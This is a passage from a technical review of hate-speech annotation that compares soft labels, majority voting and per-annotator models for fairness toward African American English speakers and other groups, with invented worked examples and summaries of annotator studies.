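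The four 2025 datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference, not abuse. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the contest did not measure whether systems could predict the labels of new annotators. A separate series of contests, EXIST, covers sexist content. ODESIA's *EXIST-2025* (2025) describes a "soft-soft" evaluation that compares a system's probability for each label with the probability derived from the annotators' votes. UNED's *Why EXIST?* lists a sixth edition for September 2026.

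## What each kind of label can change when a group is a minority of annotators

Soft labels and per-annotator models keep votes that a majority label discards, but those votes may not change the result. A group that supplies one annotator in ten can still be outvoted under both methods.

### Two invented posts

Suppose 10% of the annotators in a pool speak AAE, and the pool labels two posts. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

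The first post is harmless and written in AAE. Among outsiders (annotators who don't speak the dialect), 60% would call it abusive, compared with 10% of AAE speakers. The pool rate, the share of all annotators who would call it abusive, is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55.

The second post is an attack on AAE speakers, worded so that many outsiders miss it. Only 40% of outsiders would call it abusive, compared with 90% of AAE speakers. Its pool rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45.

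Each post goes to three annotators chosen at random. Over many posts like these, the soft labels average out at the pool rate, so a perfectly trained soft-label classifier would give that as its score. A classifier trained on majority labels learns the probability that at least two of the three annotators say "abusive". For a pool rate *p*, this is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| | Harmless AAE post | Attack on AAE speakers |
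|---|---|---|
| Soft labels (pool rate) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Majority of three | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| Both annotator groups weighted equally | 0.35 | 0.65 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the soft-label and majority-label classifiers both flag the harmless post and miss the attack. The first error widens the false positive rate gap for AAE speakers as a speaker group, and the second widens their equal opportunity gap as a target group. Moving the threshold cannot fix both errors because the harmless post scores higher than the attack, and only changing the weights can correct that order.

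In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) warn that the people a post targets may be such a small part of the annotator pool that the majority overrules them about whether it harms them, as with the second post. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in safety labels. It compares a rule-based model of each demographic group's labelling with one trained on majority labels. Most groups had rules that picked out samples they considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. The paper suggests adding these rules to the majority's model. Because the rules can only make a sample more likely to count as unsafe, adding them could change the second post's label to unsafe but could never change the first post's label to safe.

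### Why the ranking stays the same

The majority formula rises with the pool rate *p*, because its slope, 6*p*(1 − *p*), is positive for every rate between 0 and 1. The majority value also rises with the pool rate for any fixed odd number of annotators who vote independently. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of one annotator's probability of voting "abusive" on the majority equals the probability that the other annotators are evenly split. With three annotators, the other two split with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and adding this up for all three gives the slope.

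If both classifiers learned their targets perfectly, they would therefore rank all posts in the same order. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* notes that a strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves its ROC curve unchanged. The AUC is the area under this curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Borkan and colleagues' three AUC measures of group bias also depend only on the order of the scores, so they would be the same for both classifiers. The classifiers would also make the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5, because the majority formula equals 0.5 exactly when the pool rate does.

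Adding annotators from the same pool makes the majority label more likely to be wrong on these posts. Condorcet's 1785 theorem, the classic argument for majority voting, requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. A random annotator has only a 45% chance of being right about the harmless AAE post, so the majority is right less often as annotators are added. It is right 42.5% of the time with three annotators, 40.7% with five, and about 16% with 101. *Jury Theorems* also notes that people who judge well on average may usually be wrong about one particular kind of case. Annotators can likewise be reliable across a whole dataset but unreliable on posts in one dialect. With soft labels, more annotators would only measure the 0.55 more precisely.

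In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove a related result for logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each feature of a post by a weight and adds up the results. Given enough data and certain assumptions about the features, training on majority labels produces the same weights as training on every vote, but multiplied by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators. This makes the scores more extreme without changing their order or which posts score above 0.5. The proof assumes that all annotators share the same underlying weights and differ only in how noisily they apply them, so it doesn't cover two groups with different standards.

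Per-annotator models give the same result if the developer averages their outputs. Suppose the pool has 18 outsiders and two AAE speakers, and the model predicts each of them perfectly. On the harmless post, the outputs average 0.6 for the outsiders and 0.1 for the speakers, so the mean of all 20 is again 0.55. Muhumuza and colleagues, who averaged the heads in their model, acknowledge that averaging can erase minority predictions that individual heads have learned.

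Taking a majority vote among the heads, as in *Dealing with Disagreements*, can leave the minority with even less influence. If every outsider's head gives the attack a score of 0.4, all 18 count as votes for "harmless". Only two of the 20 votes are then for "abusive", although the average score is 0.45.

The separate heads still contain information that a soft label lacks. A developer who knows which annotators speak AAE can average the outputs of each group's heads separately, recover the 0.6 and the 0.1, and decide how much weight to give each group, as in jury learning.

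### How much weight the minority needs

If AAE speakers get a share *w* of the total weight, the harmless post scores 0.6 − 0.5*w* and the attack scores 0.4 + 0.5*w*. Both scores reach 0.5 when *w* is 0.2, so the group needs slightly more than double its 10% share of the pool. If a share *a* of outsiders and a share *b* of in-group annotators would call a post abusive, the break-even weight is (*a* − 0.5)/(*a* − *b*). For example, if 80% of outsiders called the harmless post abusive, the AAE speakers would need about 43% of the weight. Temperature scaling can boost minority votes by flattening the vote shares, but it only moves the harmless post's original score of 0.55 towards 0.5, never past it.

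Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, reweight labels with a method from survey research. They divide each annotator group's share of the target population by its share of the annotator pool, and duplicate labels in proportion to the result. To give the two groups in the example equal influence, each outsider's label would get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each AAE speaker's label a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

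PAIR is meant to match a population, though, and a group that is a minority of annotators is often a minority of the population too. If AAE speakers made up 15% of a platform's users, matching that share would give scores of 0.525 and 0.475, and the classifier would still get both posts wrong. Giving the group more weight than its population share means deciding that its judgement should count for more on these posts, and survey statistics alone cannot justify that decision.

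Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators. Half of the simulated population was more likely than average to find a tweet offensive, and half was less likely. When the less sensitive type supplied nine of every twelve labels, the classifier's scores differed from the true share of people who would object, and the gap grew as the difference between the two types increased. Duplicating the under-represented type's labels brought the scores back into line with those from a balanced pool. F1 hardly changed in any of these conditions, so a study that reports only F1 could miss the effect of a skewed pool. For hate speech, which accounted for only 16.7% of labels, PAIR gave no clear improvement across all tweets but showed some benefit on contested ones. In this simulation, one type was more sensitive about every tweet, whereas AAE speakers in the two-post example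 are less likely than outsiders to object to one post and more likely to object to the other. A single adjustment for sensitivity could not reproduce that pattern.

### Where real training differs

With three random annotators per post, 73% of posts in the example would have no AAE speaker among their annotators, and fewer than 3% would have two or more. Some real pools are more skewed. The dataset in *Social Bias Frames* (2019) has three labels per post from a pool that was 82% White and 4% Black. If every annotator had labelled the same number of posts, about 88% of posts would have had no Black annotator. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues conclude that recruiting a diverse pool is not enough when only a few of its members see each post.

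Reweighting the votes within each post changes nothing for the 73% of posts that no AAE speaker saw, so the average label for posts like the harmless one is 0.49 instead of 0.35. Treating every label as a separate weighted training example does give 0.35, as long as the model generalises across similar posts.

Another option is to assign one AAE speaker and two outsiders to every post. An ordinary majority vote would then label the harmless post abusive with probability 0.41 and the attack abusive with probability 0.59, so a majority-label classifier would classify both correctly. This works because it raises the speakers' share of the votes from a tenth to a third, above the break-even point of a fifth.

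Soft and majority labels can also produce different classifiers because data is limited. The majority label of three annotators carries 75% as much statistical information about the pool rate as their three separate votes when that rate is near 0.5, but only 32% when it is 0.1. The soft-label classifier can therefore learn the same ranking from fewer posts, which may help explain why Wulczyn and colleagues got a higher AUC with soft labels even when they scored against majority labels.

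Cheng and colleagues find that the advantage of training on all votes rather than majority labels depends on how well the model matches the way people label. If the match is good, the classifier's error variance is inversely proportional to the number of annotators per post when it is trained on all votes, but only to the square root of that number when it is trained on majority labels. If the match is poor, extra annotators stop helping the classifier trained on all votes, while the majority-label classifier keeps improving slowly. Neither effect gives more weight to the votes of a group that is a minority of annotators.

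The ranking argument also depends on every post having the same number of annotators. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that some posts in a Jigsaw dataset and in the *Social Bias Frames* data had labels from many people and others from few, so similar posts could end up with different toxicity rates. Singer and colleagues used a sample of 5,000 Jigsaw comments with a median of four labels per comment and a standard deviation of about 76. If one kind of post has a pool rate of 0.54 and 25 annotators, its majority label will be "abusive" about 66% of the time. A kind with a pool rate of 0.55 and three annotators will get that label only 57.5% of the time, so majority labels would rank the two kinds in the wrong order. The average soft label doesn't depend on the number of annotators, although individual soft labels vary more from post to post when there are few annotators.

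Annotators also label unequal numbers of posts. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, the annotators of the Gab posts averaged about 4,800 posts each, with a standard deviation of about 3,200. Soft labels give more influence to the people who label most, while averaging the outputs of one head per annotator weights everyone equally. If AAE speakers were 10% of annotators but supplied only 4% of the labels, soft labels would average 0.58 on the harmless post, compared with 0.55 for the averaged heads. Separate heads can correct this under-representation if the less active annotators have labelled enough posts for the model to learn from.

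Real classifiers also give similar scores to posts that people would judge differently. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two uses of a phrase. The first use accounts for 60% of the posts, and 75% of the pool would call it abusive. The second accounts for the other 40%, and only 10% of the pool would call it abusive. The soft labels average 0.49, so a model trained on them flags none of these posts. The majority labels average 0.52, so a model trained on them flags all of them. Here soft labels keep harmless posts from being flagged, but the model also misses the abusive ones. If instead 25% of the pool objected to the first use and 90% to the second, the averages would be 0.51 and 0.48, and only the soft-label model would flag the posts. Soft labels can therefore help or harm a group, depending on which posts the model confuses.

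Platforms often use thresholds other than 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, the majority-label classifier flags a post with a pool rate of 0.65, because it scores the post 0.72, but the soft-label classifier does not. At a threshold of 0.3, the soft-label classifier flags a post with a pool rate of 0.35, but the majority-label classifier scores it 0.28 and does not. Soft labels can therefore reduce false positives for a speaker group just because the classifier flags fewer posts at a high threshold. Raising the majority-label classifier's threshold from 0.7 to 0.784 would have the same effect. A fair comparison needs to match the two classifiers on a measure such as overall recall before comparing the gaps between groups.

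### Shared bias and missing groups

If 60% of AAE speakers also called the harmless post abusive, every weighting of the two groups would give 0.6, and no way of counting the votes would reveal the mistake. Annotators from all backgrounds might agree like this if, for example, they saw the post without the conversation around it.

Majority voting can enlarge a bias that all annotators share. Suppose every annotator flags harmless posts about one target group with probability 0.6 and other harmless posts with probability 0.5. The gap is 10 percentage points for a single annotator, 15 for a majority vote of three and 23 for a majority vote of nine. Singer and colleagues derive an upper limit on this effect for small crowds, and the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators. Soft labels would keep the gap at 10 points.

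FairCrowd adjusts the threshold for each group until nearly equal shares of posts are labelled abusive. This can counter a bias that annotators share, because it doesn't rely on any annotator having been right. But it also treats a real difference in abuse as bias. If comments that mention a minority group really contain more attacks, forcing equal shares means missing some of those attacks or flagging more harmless comments elsewhere.

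Reweighting becomes unreliable when a group is nearly absent from the pool. If 4% of annotators are Black, giving them half the total weight would make each of their labels count 24 times as much as anyone else's. A few people's habits would then stand in for the whole group's judgement. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well 1,481 sentiment annotators agreed with the majority label beyond chance. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, but the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26, so on that task individuals differed far more than the group averages did. Race is also an imprecise proxy for dialect, since not every Black annotator speaks AAE.

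If no AAE speaker labelled any posts, the soft labels for the two posts would average 0.6 and 0.4, and a per-annotator model would have no output head trained on an AAE speaker's labels. PAIR would have to divide by AAE speakers' share of the annotator pool, which would be zero. The missing judgements would have to come from outside the dataset, most directly from new annotators who speak AAE.

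## Studies of annotators: who disagrees about dialect and identity

In the two-post example, AAE speakers and outsiders differed by 50 percentage points on each post. Studies of real annotators mostly find much smaller differences between demographic groups, and the main study of AAE posts found no clear difference between Black and white annotators. Annotators' political beliefs and what they know about a post's author seem to matter more.

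### Dialect in the labels and the classifiers

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, measured how strongly labels correlate with dialect in two of the Twitter datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested: Davidson's earlier one, with about 25,000 tweets, and the Founta data, with about 100,000. They used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson data and at about 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta data. Its correlations with the hate labels were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14). These correlations don't separate the effect of biased labelling from that of keyword sampling.

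They then trained a neural network on each dataset and counted its errors on unseen tweets, treating the dataset's own labels as correct.

| Training data | Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned English tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Called offensive, but labelled otherwise | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | Called abusive, but labelled otherwise | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson | Called harmless, but labelled offensive or hateful | 1.1% | 7.9% |
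| Founta | Called harmless, but labelled abusive, hateful or spam | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The annotators had not labelled the tweets in the top two rows offensive or abusive, so the classifiers exaggerated the pattern in the labels as well as copying it. Recounting the votes on those tweets would not have prevented the errors, but softer labels on other AAE tweets might have weakened the link the classifiers learned between the dialect and offence.

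Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. The one trained on the Davidson data gave the "offensive" label an average probability of 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. When they sorted a different collection of tweets by dialect, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap by race is probably smaller because many Black people don't use AAE in most of their tweets.

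### What annotators know about the author

The same paper reports an experiment on whether context changes the labels. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each of three conditions. A control group saw only the text. Another group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The last group had instructions to consider the author's likely race directly. These are the shares of "yes" answers for AAE tweets:

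| Condition | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect shown | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of author considered | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers were themselves offended. The workers, about 75% of whom were white, gave noticeably different labels after learning one more fact. Keeping annotators' individual votes cannot recover the judgements they would have made if they had known that fact.

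Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment had no independent check on which tweets were harmless, and the researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels. It shows that context changes labels, but not that the new labels are more accurate or make a classifier fairer.

### Beliefs matter more than race

A later project asked who gives the harsher ratings. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Some posts were anti-Black, some were in AAE, and some only contained swearwords. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a "racist beliefs" scale that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. The correlations with ratings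 of racism were:

| Annotator's belief | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | Not significant |

Annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to see racism in anti-Black posts and slightly more likely to see it in AAE posts. If their labels dominate a dataset, a classifier trained on it could miss attacks on Black people while wrongly flagging Black speakers. But racist beliefs account for about 33% of the variation between annotators on anti-Black posts and under 1% on AAE posts, based on the squared correlations.

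A second study in the same paper covered 571 posts, each rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Conservatives again rated AAE posts as more racist, and this time also as more offensive. The association was strongest for posts containing the "-a" spelling of the n-word, which is far more common in AAE tweets. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts.

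Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to find AAE more offensive than Black annotators would, but in the 15-post study the two groups did not differ significantly (*d* = 0.14, the difference between the averages in standard deviations). Only about 83 participants were Black, so the 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.23, which rules out a large difference but not a modest one. The study also compared annotators by race, which is only a proxy for whether they speak AAE.

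Later work sometimes misreports this finding. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites both of Sap's papers as evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate AAE as toxic. The 2019 experiment varied what annotators knew about a tweet, not who they were, and Sap's later paper found no such difference.

On this evidence, giving Black annotators more weight would do little to reduce false positives on AAE posts. A per-annotator model might do better, because it could learn, without data on anyone's race, that some annotators tolerate anti-Black posts and object to AAE. The developer would still have to decide whose predicted labels to trust.

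### Small differences on posts about identity

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black participants rated anti-Black posts as modestly more offensive than white participants did. The average ratings were 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5 (*d* = 0.30).

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, is the largest survey here and covers posts of all kinds. In it, 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person rated 20 comments, and each comment had five raters. At least one rater disagreed with the others on 85% of comments, partly because the researchers deliberately chose many comments likely to divide people.

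They estimated how each trait changed the odds of rating a comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits constant. Odds are the chance of a "toxic" rating divided by the chance of any other. If someone without the trait would call 30% of comments toxic, their odds are 0.43. Identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplies the odds by 1.64, to 0.70, which corresponds to 41% of comments. The last column applies the same calculation to other traits:

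| Trait | Odds multiplied by | Share called toxic, if 30% without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 | 39% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | 0.78 | 25% |

Women and men did not differ significantly. LGBTQ+ participants had a lower threshold for calling comments toxic in general. This result is often cited as evidence that they see harm that others miss, and they may, but the figure covers comments on any subject. Using their labels would probably catch more abuse and also flag more posts overall, including some harmless ones by LGBTQ+ people. Very religious participants had an even lower threshold, and the two groups could easily object to different comments.

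Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, focused on comments about particular groups. They recruited one pool of African American annotators, one of LGBTQ annotators and a control pool of people who were neither. All three pools rated the same 25,500 news-site comments, with five ratings per comment from each pool. A third of the comments came from a search for mentions of African Americans, a third from a search for mentions of LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. The table converts their results into each pool's odds of applying a label, relative to the control pool:

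| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Apart from threats, the average differences are tiny, and the LGBTQ figure for toxicity is far below the 1.64 in the Kumar survey. One likely reason is that Goyal and colleagues trained their annotators. They supplied a definition of "toxic" and admitted only annotators who scored at least 75% on a 50-question screening task that explained their mistakes, whereas Kumar and colleagues let participants decide what the word meant.

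The average difference between pools can also be small because larger disagreements on individual comments cancel out. On about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. Two groups of five annotators from the same pool would also differ this much on some comments, so not all of these differences are due to the annotators' identity. But 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the averages matched exactly.

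The most extreme cases resemble the two invented posts. Four of the five control annotators rated "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, and no LGBTQ annotator did. All five LGBTQ annotators, but no control annotator, objected to a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the comments with the largest differences, so the examples don't show how common such posts are.

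### Separating strict annotators from sensitive ones

An annotator may give a post a high rating because the post is hateful, because they rate everything strictly, or because they are sensitive to attacks on one group. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, separated these explanations with a method that examiners use to adjust for strict and lenient markers. Their data covered 50,000 comments and 10,000 annotators, who answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was disrespectful or called for violence.

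The model predicts the odds that an annotator will choose one step of the rating scale over the step below it:

log(odds) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is (genocide is more extreme than disrespect), α is how strict the annotator is about giving high ratings, and τ is how rarely annotators take that step on the scale. If θ is 1, δ is 0.5 and the other terms are 0, the log odds are 0.5 and the annotator picks the higher rating 62% of the time. With the same values but an α of 1, the annotator picks it 38% of the time.

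Sachdeva and colleagues then estimated α twice for each annotator, once from comments targeting Black people and once from comments targeting white people. For the median Black annotator, the odds of a higher rating were 1.42 times as high when the comment targeted Black people. In the example, that would raise the probability from 62% to 70%. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97, almost no difference. A related analysis of eight racial groups found that white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were more sensitive to comments about their own group. Latinx annotators were not, although the dataset included many of their ratings.

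Individuals varied widely within each group, and most people's estimated preference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of this spread is measurement error, because these annotators had rated an average of at most about six relevant comments each. The model also cannot detect a bias that all annotators share. If everyone were too lenient about attacks on Black people, the model would estimate that those comments were less hateful, since lowering θ and α by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged.

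Together with the anti-Black ratings in *Annotators with Attitudes*, this is reasonable evidence that in-group annotators notice somewhat more abuse aimed at their own group. Their labels could therefore help narrow an equal opportunity gap. Neither study supports the conclusion that their labels could also reduce false positives on AAE.

### Classifiers trained on each group's labels

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether these differences carry over to classifiers. They trained one BERT model on each pool's ratings, using the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, and measured AUC on three existing test sets:

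| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences built from templates | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of hate-speech test cases | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, real news-site comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

No pool's labels gave the best results on all three test sets. The labels in those sets did not come from specialised pools, so a model that correctly learns its pool's view can be marked wrong where that view differs from the test labels.

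The model trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels had a higher BPSN AUC than the control model for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and a slightly higher one for "gay", so it was less prone to flagging harmless sentences that contain those words. The model trained on African American annotators' labels did better than the control on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". This suggests that LGBTQ annotators' labels can reduce bias against LGBTQ people, while another minority's labels can increase it. However, the evidence comes from template sentences, and Borkan and colleagues had already greatly improved results for "gay" by adding harmless examples.

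Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, made a similar comparison with Wulczyn's Wikipedia comments. For each trait, they trained 20 classifiers per group on the same comments, with each label coming from six annotators in that group. These are the average F1 scores on test sets labelled by each group:

| Classifier trained on labels from | Tested on labels from the same group | Tested on labels from the other group |
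|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| People over 30 | 0.870 | 0.858 |
| People under 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.861 |
| More than high school | 0.830 | 0.839 |

The differences by language, age and education were statistically significant, but those by gender were not. In each comparison, one group's classifier predicted both groups' labels better than the other's did. For example, the classifier trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' judgements better than the one trained on non-native speakers' own labels. If the groups had opposing standards, each group's classifier should have been best at predicting its own group's labels, so the groups seem more likely to differ in how readily or consistently they recognise attacks. The dataset does not record annotators' race, so it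 can't be used to test whether the same is true of racial groups.

### Carelessness, vague rules or different views

Annotators might disagree mostly because they are careless or because nobody has told them exactly what counts as abuse. Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidelines matter. They distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks for annotators' own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one stated policy. They randomly assigned 60 people to three equal groups, which all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

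| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, measures agreement beyond chance. Agreement was much lower in the group asked for opinions and the group given a short definition, and the short definition did no better than asking for opinions. Random assignment should have spread careless annotators evenly across the groups, so carelessness cannot explain the gap. The two groups also disagreed about much the same posts. Röttger and colleagues argue that most existing datasets fall between surveying annotators' opinions and applying one rule, and so do neither well.

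This supports the sceptic's point about unclear guidelines, but not the conclusion that the outvoted annotators were wrong. Detailed guidelines produce agreement because their writers have already decided the question. Annotators told to count every use of a reclaimed slur as hateful could agree almost perfectly and still flag many harmless AAE posts. Röttger and colleagues make the related point that guidelines may leave out marginalised people's views if those people take no part in writing them. Outsiders can at least see and challenge the choice when the rule is written down.

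The link with beliefs is harder to dismiss as noise, because careless annotators would not produce a correlation of −0.57 between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts. General strictness can't explain the results in *Annotators with Attitudes* either. A strict annotator would rate both anti-Black and AAE posts more harshly, but people with racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts less harshly and AAE posts more harshly. That disagreement reflects viewpoints, but not all viewpoints deserve more influence, and soft labels give the votes of people who excuse racism the same weight as the votes of people who recognise it.

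Röttger and colleagues recommend prescriptive labels for a platform with a written rule. If annotators then disagree, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the right response is to correct the label or rewrite the guideline. A soft label of 0.67 would teach the classifier to reproduce the confusion. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators don't usually record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they should. A moderation team could then tell whether two annotators had applied different rules or had read the same rule differently.

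A written rule doesn't make in-group annotators unnecessary, though. Suppose the policy bans insults but allows friendly teasing. To apply it to "boy shut up, you a mess", annotators have to recognise teasing in AAE, however good the guidelines are. Annotators who know the dialect can serve as experts on what the post means, and outsiders shouldn't outvote them on that. Some rules also depend on how people react. Goyal and colleagues defined a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion, so the reactions of the people a comment targets are direct evidence of whether it breaks the rule.

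Descriptive labels suit tools that let users choose what they see, or research into how opinions differ. But the labels have to represent the relevant population, which Röttger and colleagues estimate takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post.

### How much demographics explain

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, annotators' race accounted for only about 1% of the variance in how offensive they found anti-Black posts, and 0.2% for AAE posts. For anti-Black posts, political leaning accounted for 14% and racist beliefs for 26%. These shares are converted from the reported effect sizes, and they overlap because the traits are correlated.

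Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets, including the Kumar data and the hate-speech corpus that Sachdeva and colleagues used. Their statistical model includes a personal baseline for each annotator, so that one unusually strict person who labelled many items isn't mistaken for a group difference. In the hate-speech corpus and a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own. An earlier analysis of the Reddit data, which didn't include personal baselines, had found such effects.

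Some combinations did matter. In the hate-speech corpus, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. In a third dataset, women tended to give higher ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. A group that does not rate posts more harshly overall can therefore still differ from others on certain posts, which is the kind of difference that matters for group bias.

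The method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it can miss real ones. In the Kumar data, only two annotator traits had an effect in all three of the samples that Maurer and colleagues analysed: whether the person was happy to see the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are so similar to a toxicity rating that including them may have hidden any effect of demographics.

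Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for posts whose ratings split into clusters. Their measure is 0 when the ratings have a single peak, and it rises towards 1 as a second peak approaches the height of the first. For example, ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 score 0.67. For each post, they then searched for any group of at least three annotators whose ratings had a single peak. Some posts in the Kumar and *Annotators with Attitudes* data had no such group. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that no grouping of those posts' annotators, known or hidden, could explain the split.

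That conclusion depends heavily on the number of annotators. Ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 contain no group of three with a single peak, but any 11 people using a five-point scale must include three who gave the same rating, so the "unexplainable" disagreement would disappear. The result reflects having only five or six annotators per post more than it reflects how much disagreement is individual.

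Their second, more informative measure compares the split within a demographic group with the split in random groups of the same size, on a scale from −1 to 1. Race had statistically significant effects, with sizes between 0.04 and 0.21, in all four datasets except *Annotators with Attitudes*. The paper's explanation of positive and negative values contradicts its formula, so only the sizes are safe to interpret. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found that estimates became more reliable as the number of annotators per post rose to about 20, but improved little after that.

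Even when researchers find group effects, these may be specific to the annotators they sampled. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 annotators of one dataset in half. The two samples had similar demographics and had rated the same comments, but only about half of the effects they found appeared in both.

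## Experiments that score soft and majority labels on group fairness

Differences between annotator groups in surveys are mostly small, so soft labels may not preserve enough of a minority's judgement to change how a classifier treats that minority. The direct test is to train the same model on soft labels and on majority labels, then compare the results for each group. Few researchers have done this. Some define groups by whom the posts are about, and others by who annotated them.

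The most thorough test so far is by Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*. They trained two language models, RoBERTa (about 100 million parameters) and the newer OLMo 2 (7 billion), with majority labels and with four methods that keep disagreement. The first two methods are repeated labelling and ordinary soft labels. The third also uses soft labels but replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The fourth trains the model directly to maximise soft F1, the score they also use to evaluate it.

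Kurniawan and colleagues used two datasets. SBIC, the *Social Bias Frames* data, contains social media posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as offensive, not offensive or "maybe". The crowdworkers also named the groups that each post targeted, which the researchers sorted into seven categories: race, gender, culture, disability, body, social and victim. The groups in this experiment are therefore target groups, so it doesn't measure how the models treat posts by AAE speakers or any other speaker group.

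The other dataset, TAG, has about 11,000 requests for legal help sent to Justice Connect, an Australian charity that finds volunteer lawyers. An average of 5.5 practising lawyers read each request and marked which of 33 areas of law it involved. Here the groups are the people who wrote the requests, such as older people, low-income earners and people at risk of homelessness.

### How the fairness score works

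The score starts from soft F1, which measures how well a model's probabilities match the annotators' votes for one label:

soft F1 = 2 × Σ min(*P*, *Q*) / Σ (*P* + *Q*)

For each post, *P* is the share of annotators who chose the label and *Q* is the model's probability for it. Suppose a test set has three posts about disabled people. The shares of annotators who called them offensive are 0.67, 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Adding the smaller of *P* and *Q* for each post gives 1.47, and adding all six numbers gives 3.57, so soft F1 is 2 × 1.47/3.57, or 0.82.

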